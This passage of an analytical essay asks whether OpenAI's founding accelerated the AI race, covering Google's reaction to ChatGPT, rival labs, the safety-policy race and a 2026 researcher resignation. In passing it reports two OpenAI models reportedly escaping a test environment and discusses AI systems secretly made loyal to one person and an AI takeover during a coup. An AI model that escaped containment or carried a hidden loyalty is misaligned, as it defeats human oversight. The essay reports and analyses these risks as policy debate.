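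That month *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, later said he had not issued one himself, but Google did change course. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. An advertisement for Bard contained an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the error became public. In April Google merged its in-house laboratory, Google Brain, with DeepMind. Pichai said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI."

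Google's response to ChatGPT is the best-documented link between OpenAI and a faster race. Google had kept LaMDA from general release for a year and a half, but it released a chatbot based on LaMDA within four months of ChatGPT's launch. The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind is harder to attribute to OpenAI, because Google had good reason to combine two laboratories that competed for the same computers. Google, under pressure from OpenAI, put Demis Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory. OpenAI's founders are unlikely to have wanted this, since they had set out seven years earlier to stop him from winning the race.

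### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Dario Amodei helped develop the technology behind ChatGPT before leaving OpenAI at the end of 2020. He and several colleagues founded Anthropic the following year. Karen Hao (2026), writing in the Japanese magazine *Toyo Keizai*, attributed his departure to a deep conflict with Altman over the safety of superintelligent AI. Musk gave a compatible explanation, telling *The Economist* that the group had lost trust in Altman's leadership (The News International, *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, 2026). The outline of Hao's book presents OpenAI and Anthropic as differing more in style than in substance.

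The split produced another leading developer, Anthropic. In July 2026 Musk called the company "obviously currently the leader in AI," according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the field. OpenAI and Anthropic have also raced each other to the stock market. BNN Bloomberg reported that Anthropic announced a confidential filing on 1 June and OpenAI followed a week later, each hoping that going first would shape how investors valued them both.

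In 2023, the year he started xAI, Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. But in 2024, xAI built a data center with 100,000 graphics processors in 122 days. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after joining the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, and founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said they would release no product before a safe superintelligence. The company still competes for researchers and money, and it raised $1 billion within three months of its founding.

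The three companies may not all be consequences of OpenAI's founding. Successful laboratories tend to lose people to startups, and Google and DeepMind alumni founded Character.AI and Inflection without OpenAI's help. Amodei had worked at Google Brain and might have left it to start a company too. Anthropic is the strongest example, because its founders had worked together on GPT-3 and left as a group. xAI is a weaker one, because Musk already had the means and the desire to start an AI company.

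The influence also reached companies with no former OpenAI staff. AI Now Institute's *AI Generated Business* (2024) called OpenAI the driving force that most, if not all, of the new AI companies were "reacting to, emulating, or feeding off." This description doesn't establish what those companies would have done without a company to follow.

Musk now agrees with his critics. He told *The Economist* in July 2026 that backing OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had sped up the race when he had meant to do the opposite, The News International reported. His account carries some weight because he helped found OpenAI and the admission is unflattering. But he also said that every path in AI now leads to faster development. If that was already true in 2015, founding OpenAI made less difference than he thinks. The claim is also convenient for him, because he now runs an AI company.

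### What if nobody had founded OpenAI?

The case that OpenAI made little difference starts with Google, which had the transformer, working chatbots, its own AI chips and plenty of money. The amount of computing a dollar could buy was also doubling every two or three years. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took perhaps a few million dollars' worth of computing, which many companies could already have afforded. Large companies would eventually have seen that they could make money from AI.

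Readers of *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* disagreed about this in 2023. One thought OpenAI's actions had sped up AI. Another said it was unclear whether its work had been pivotal, compared with what would have happened otherwise. A third said that if AGI is possible, market forces will produce it "sooner or later," which is probably right but leaves open whether OpenAI sped up its development.

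The profit argument also does not easily explain Google's behavior before ChatGPT. Google wanted profit as much in 2021 as in 2023, but it made most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might have taken that business away. Google therefore had reason to wait until a competitor forced it to act. An organization other than OpenAI could have been that competitor, but it probably had to be one with less to lose than Google.

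Other companies released chatbots and language models in the months before ChatGPT. Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, and Character.AI opened to the public in September. In November Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, but withdrew the public demo after three days because it produced convincing nonsense. None of these set off a rush like the one that followed ChatGPT, so without OpenAI the public might have waited another year or two for a chatbot good enough to alarm Google.

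If OpenAI had not been founded, its founders might have backed a different laboratory. Removing one event changes others, and not always in the direction we expect. One reader of the Toxoplasma post made a similar point about the atomic bomb, objecting to blaming even the letter that urged Roosevelt to study nuclear weapons without first considering the alternatives. In one alternative, nobody stops Enrico Fermi from publishing his results on graphite, a material useful for building reactors.

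There appears to be no published estimate of how much OpenAI's existence sped up AI development, in months or years. People have offered guesses in blog comments without showing how they reached them. One guessed that OpenAI did not speed anything up by more than twelve months.

Any estimate of how much OpenAI sped up AI would depend on whether it measured research or public release. Suppose that without OpenAI, Google had built something like GPT-3 a year later and kept it private for another three years. Research would have been one year behind at first, but public release would have come much later. The delay in research would then have grown, because much of the money that has paid for larger models since 2022 came from investors who had seen what ChatGPT could do. OpenAI may therefore have affected research more through the competition it set off than through its own early results.

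## Is the lesson to warn less, or to found fewer rivals?

People who think founding OpenAI sped up AI development disagree about what should have happened instead. Some think the warnings about AI did more harm than good. Others think the warnings were sound and the founders drew the wrong conclusion from them. The founders' defenders answer that Google building AGI alone would have been worse.

### The case against public warnings

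Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that a decade of talk about doom had mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time somebody raised the alarm. The timing doesn't fit this very well. The warnings were prominent from 2014, but the surge in investment came after ChatGPT, when investors had a popular product to look at. His argument fits OpenAI's founding better, because a few rich and capable people did act on their fears.

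Kulveit, whose remark about symbiosis started much of this discussion, wanted more people to give interviews like his, ideally academics and employees of companies outside the race. He preferred to say that people could lose control over the future, and avoided lines like "your kids will die." When an interviewer asked whether we couldn't just shut down a dangerous system, he answered that shutting down the New York Stock Exchange would be practically impossible, because enough people would always defend it. He was reluctant to describe a specific disaster in detail, since listeners would think of a way to prevent it and stop worrying.

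This is good advice for avoiding panic, but it probably would not have prevented OpenAI's founding. Altman's first email to Musk shows no sign of panic, and a calmer account of the danger would not have changed his belief that nobody could stop AI.

One reader of Kulveit's post objected that warnings might draw some people into building AI, but would draw many more into safety research and campaigns for laws that delay AGI. There is some support for this. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. But they signed after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a test environment, so warnings weren't the only cause, and many of the signers were building the technology they wanted to slow. The number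 of people drawn to each side can also be a poor measure of the effect of warnings, because one founder with a billion dollars may matter more than hundreds of campaigners.

Readers of *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* asked what the alternative to warning was. One argued that if nobody mentioned the danger, companies would build AI anyway, "maybe just a bit slower," and nobody would be prepared for it. This reader thought the only other way to discourage investors was to tell them that AI was empty hype, which was too obvious a lie to work. That was surely right by 2023, but it is less clear for 2014, when few people with money took AGI seriously and a book could change what a billionaire did. The slight delay is also the point at issue, since the extra time might have been useful.

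The reader who objected to blaming the letter to Roosevelt for the atomic bomb also objected to blaming Einstein's 1905 work on relativity. This is fair as a point about blame, and it applies to Bostrom, who did not ask anyone to start a company. But Einstein's 1905 work was not a warning. The letter is a closer parallel. Einstein signed it in 1939 to warn that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and it helped start the American program. Germany gave up any serious attempt in 1942. When scientists on the Manhattan Project learned late in 1944 that there was no German bomb, Joseph Rotblat left, but almost everyone else stayed and the project continued, even though fear of a German bomb had started it.

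Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, also argues against doom talk. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief," but it also describes humanity's passage through powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable." He evidently sees no danger in believing that AI itself is inevitable, though Altman's example suggests that this belief can be dangerous too.

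### Does "it will happen anyway" mean "we should build it"?

Even if Altman was right that nobody could stop AI, people might still have influenced when it arrived, under what laws and with how much care. Founding a new laboratory made sense only if it would do more good than harm. The worked example of entering a race showed that this depends heavily on how much the new laboratory makes everyone hurry.

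Altman also had the option of publishing a letter calling for regulation. On 24 June 2015, in a message included in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he told Musk that "the right plan with the regulation letter" was to wait until the laboratory was going. He would then release it with a message to the effect that, "now that we are doing this," he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. He offered to leave Musk's name off, and he suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out. The letter does not come up again in the emails of the following year.

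Waiting to ask for regulation had some merit. In 2015 legislators had almost nothing to regulate, and they might have listened more closely to someone building AI than to an investor. But waiting also meant that OpenAI had a stake in the rules by the time it asked for them. Altman had promised in May 2015 that the project would "aggressively support all regulation." Eleven years later, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports, New York state legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

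The founders also heard an objection to their plan within a month of the launch. On 2 January 2016, someone emailed Musk about his recent interviews praising open-source AI. The sender, whose name does not appear in the published version, said that openness was no "panacea" for the safety problem, that there were good arguments that Musk's approach was "actually very dangerous," and that it might increase the risk to the world. The sender linked to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay Scott Alexander had published two weeks earlier, and asked for Musk's counterarguments.

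Alexander argued in his essay that if every advance is public, anyone can use it at once, and the person who takes the fewest precautions will usually move first. A careful group that keeps its work private can use its lead to make the system safe, but it would lose that lead by publishing everything. Alexander accepted that openness would help if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, because it would keep anyone from dominating others by owning the only copy.

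Musk forwarded the email, and Sutskever replied within an hour. He summarized the objection fairly. If AI made a sudden jump in ability (a "hard takeoff"), and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous" with enormous amounts of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He answered that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science." He thought sharing was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes," and Musk agreed.

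Sutskever had conceded the point about openness, but his solution, to stop publishing as OpenAI neared AGI, brought back the problem OpenAI was supposed to solve. Brockman hoped that many equally capable agents would keep a bad one in check, which can't happen if one laboratory keeps those capabilities to itself. In his draft answers for *Wired*, Brockman did admit that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Nobody in the exchange asked whether two private laboratories would be safer than one.

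### Would Google alone have been worse?

The best defense of the founders is that they meant OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI development, has described this argument sympathetically while also showing the downsides of what they did. In a June 2025 video clip, reported in Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*, he said that Hassabis had planned to build AGI first, with Google's resources, and then use the lead to make it safe. He said OpenAI's founders wanted a "countervailing force" that would "do it right and distribute it to everybody."

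Kokotajlo joined OpenAI long after 2015 and cited the lawsuit emails, so his account is not independent evidence of the founders' motives. But he adds that competition has a downside, because a developer far ahead of everyone can stop and fix a problem, and a strong competitor takes that freedom away.

DeepMind might not have used its lead this way. Hassabis did not own the company, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had turned down DeepMind's long-running request for more independence. If he had wanted to pause, Google might have overruled him. That supports the OpenAI founders' distrust of Google, though not necessarily of Hassabis.

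OpenAI partly worked as a check on concentrated power, because none of today's three leading developers can dictate to the others. But three is still a small number, and Kokotajlo told podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about "10 minds" would decide almost everything.

It is harder to say whether the laboratories made one another more careful, and nobody appears to have studied this systematically. Amodei (2026) believes they did. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* described a "Race to the Top," in which a company adopts a safe practice and its rivals copy it to avoid losing people. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing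 this a few times.

The history of safety policies gives him some support. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI copied it with its own version that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Competition with these rivals then helped to weaken Anthropic's policy. In February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which credited the wording to Axios, reported that the company would now hold back dangerous AI only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."

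Anthropic has shown restraint since then. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported Amodei's statement that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months. A company near the front can do this more easily than one that is behind, as we would expect from the revised policy. Security gives the counterweight argument less support. Rodriguez's introduction to the Kokotajlo interview noted that AI companies don't adopt the measures most likely to stop Chinese spies from stealing AI models, because those measures would slow them down against their competitors.

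Amodei concedes that his strategy works better for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field." But his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), gives a reason to think early acceleration did limited harm. He argued that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. If so, losing a year in 2020 hurt safety research less than losing a year now would. However, a head start in 2020 probably also brought today's models forward, leaving legislators less time to prepare for them. The competitors that came out of OpenAI also make it harder to slow down now, when Amodei thinks the extra time would be most useful.

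### Seizing power before someone else does

The same reasoning came up in 2025, when a group of researchers warned that a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to stage a coup. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order, and AI systems loyal to one person would remove that check. The researchers also feared that the head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to him or her and have them pass that loyalty on to later systems.

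One reader suggested that in a "cynical world," leaders who believed this would install their own allies at the AI companies and perhaps speed up the race with China. Another person replied that this was "just doing a coup before someone else does." They pointed out that only one small group can win that way, so anyone who tries it will probably lose, and that allies can turn on each other, as had happened with OpenAI. They thought it would be better to join with everyone else to prevent coups altogether.

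Suppose a human coup would destroy 10% of the value of the future and an AI takeover would destroy nearly all of it. One argument was that if a coup ruled out an AI takeover, anyone who put the chance of a takeover above 10% should prefer the coup. The reply was that the coup would mostly replace futures in which nobody seized power. Because most people would oppose the plot, the plotter would have to rely heavily on AI, which would make it easier for a disobedient AI to take over. An AI that did hand power to the plotter would probably have been obedient enough not to take over anyway.

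The reply also applies, in a milder form, to OpenAI's founders, though they were not plotting a coup. They justified a risky step by comparing it with an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis. They should also have compared it with the less dramatic possibility that Google would build AGI slowly and under some public control.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months. He had moved there from OpenAI partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, the kind of choice that Amodei's race to the top depends on. Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes his posts on X, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves." This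 is the same argument that was made in 2015 for founding OpenAI as a counterweight, but the people who now believe it distrust OpenAI too.

Two senior colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026). The commercial pressure matters because a company that must stay ahead for everyone's safety also makes a great deal of money by staying ahead.

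Axios noted the suspicion that such warnings are advertising, meant to raise valuations and attract rules that favor the biggest companies. That is hard to believe of Coxon, who left before any of his Anthropic shares vested (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), though he kept his equity in OpenAI. Forlini (2026) made a better complaint in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, that he gave regulators no specific examples of negligence to act on. She also said he proposed no remedy, which is a little unfair, because he had mentioned agreements among American companies to slow down and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

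The Next Web called the companies' position "not hypocrisy but a trap," since each believes that if it stops, someone less worried will take the lead. The computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, did not think they were trapped. He thought the danger came from a narrow class of systems, AI agents equipped for hacking that run for days without supervision, and that the companies could stop developing them and lose almost no revenue. If he is right, at least part of the race is optional. But he gave no figures, and he does not believe such agents could become superintelligent, which is the prospect that worries Coxon and Hubinger.

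Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him." *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), pointed out that they agreed only about the danger. Coxon had raised a possible ban, while Amodei wrote in his September essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training." Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a deal with authoritarian states. In November he wrote that stopping or pausing AI was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) replied to the September essay that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, given that Amodei's company was winning the race.

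The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made a simpler case against stopping on the day Coxon resigned. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. Altman had said much the same about humanity in general in 2015. By November 2026 the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline, but it does not commit either country to slowing down.
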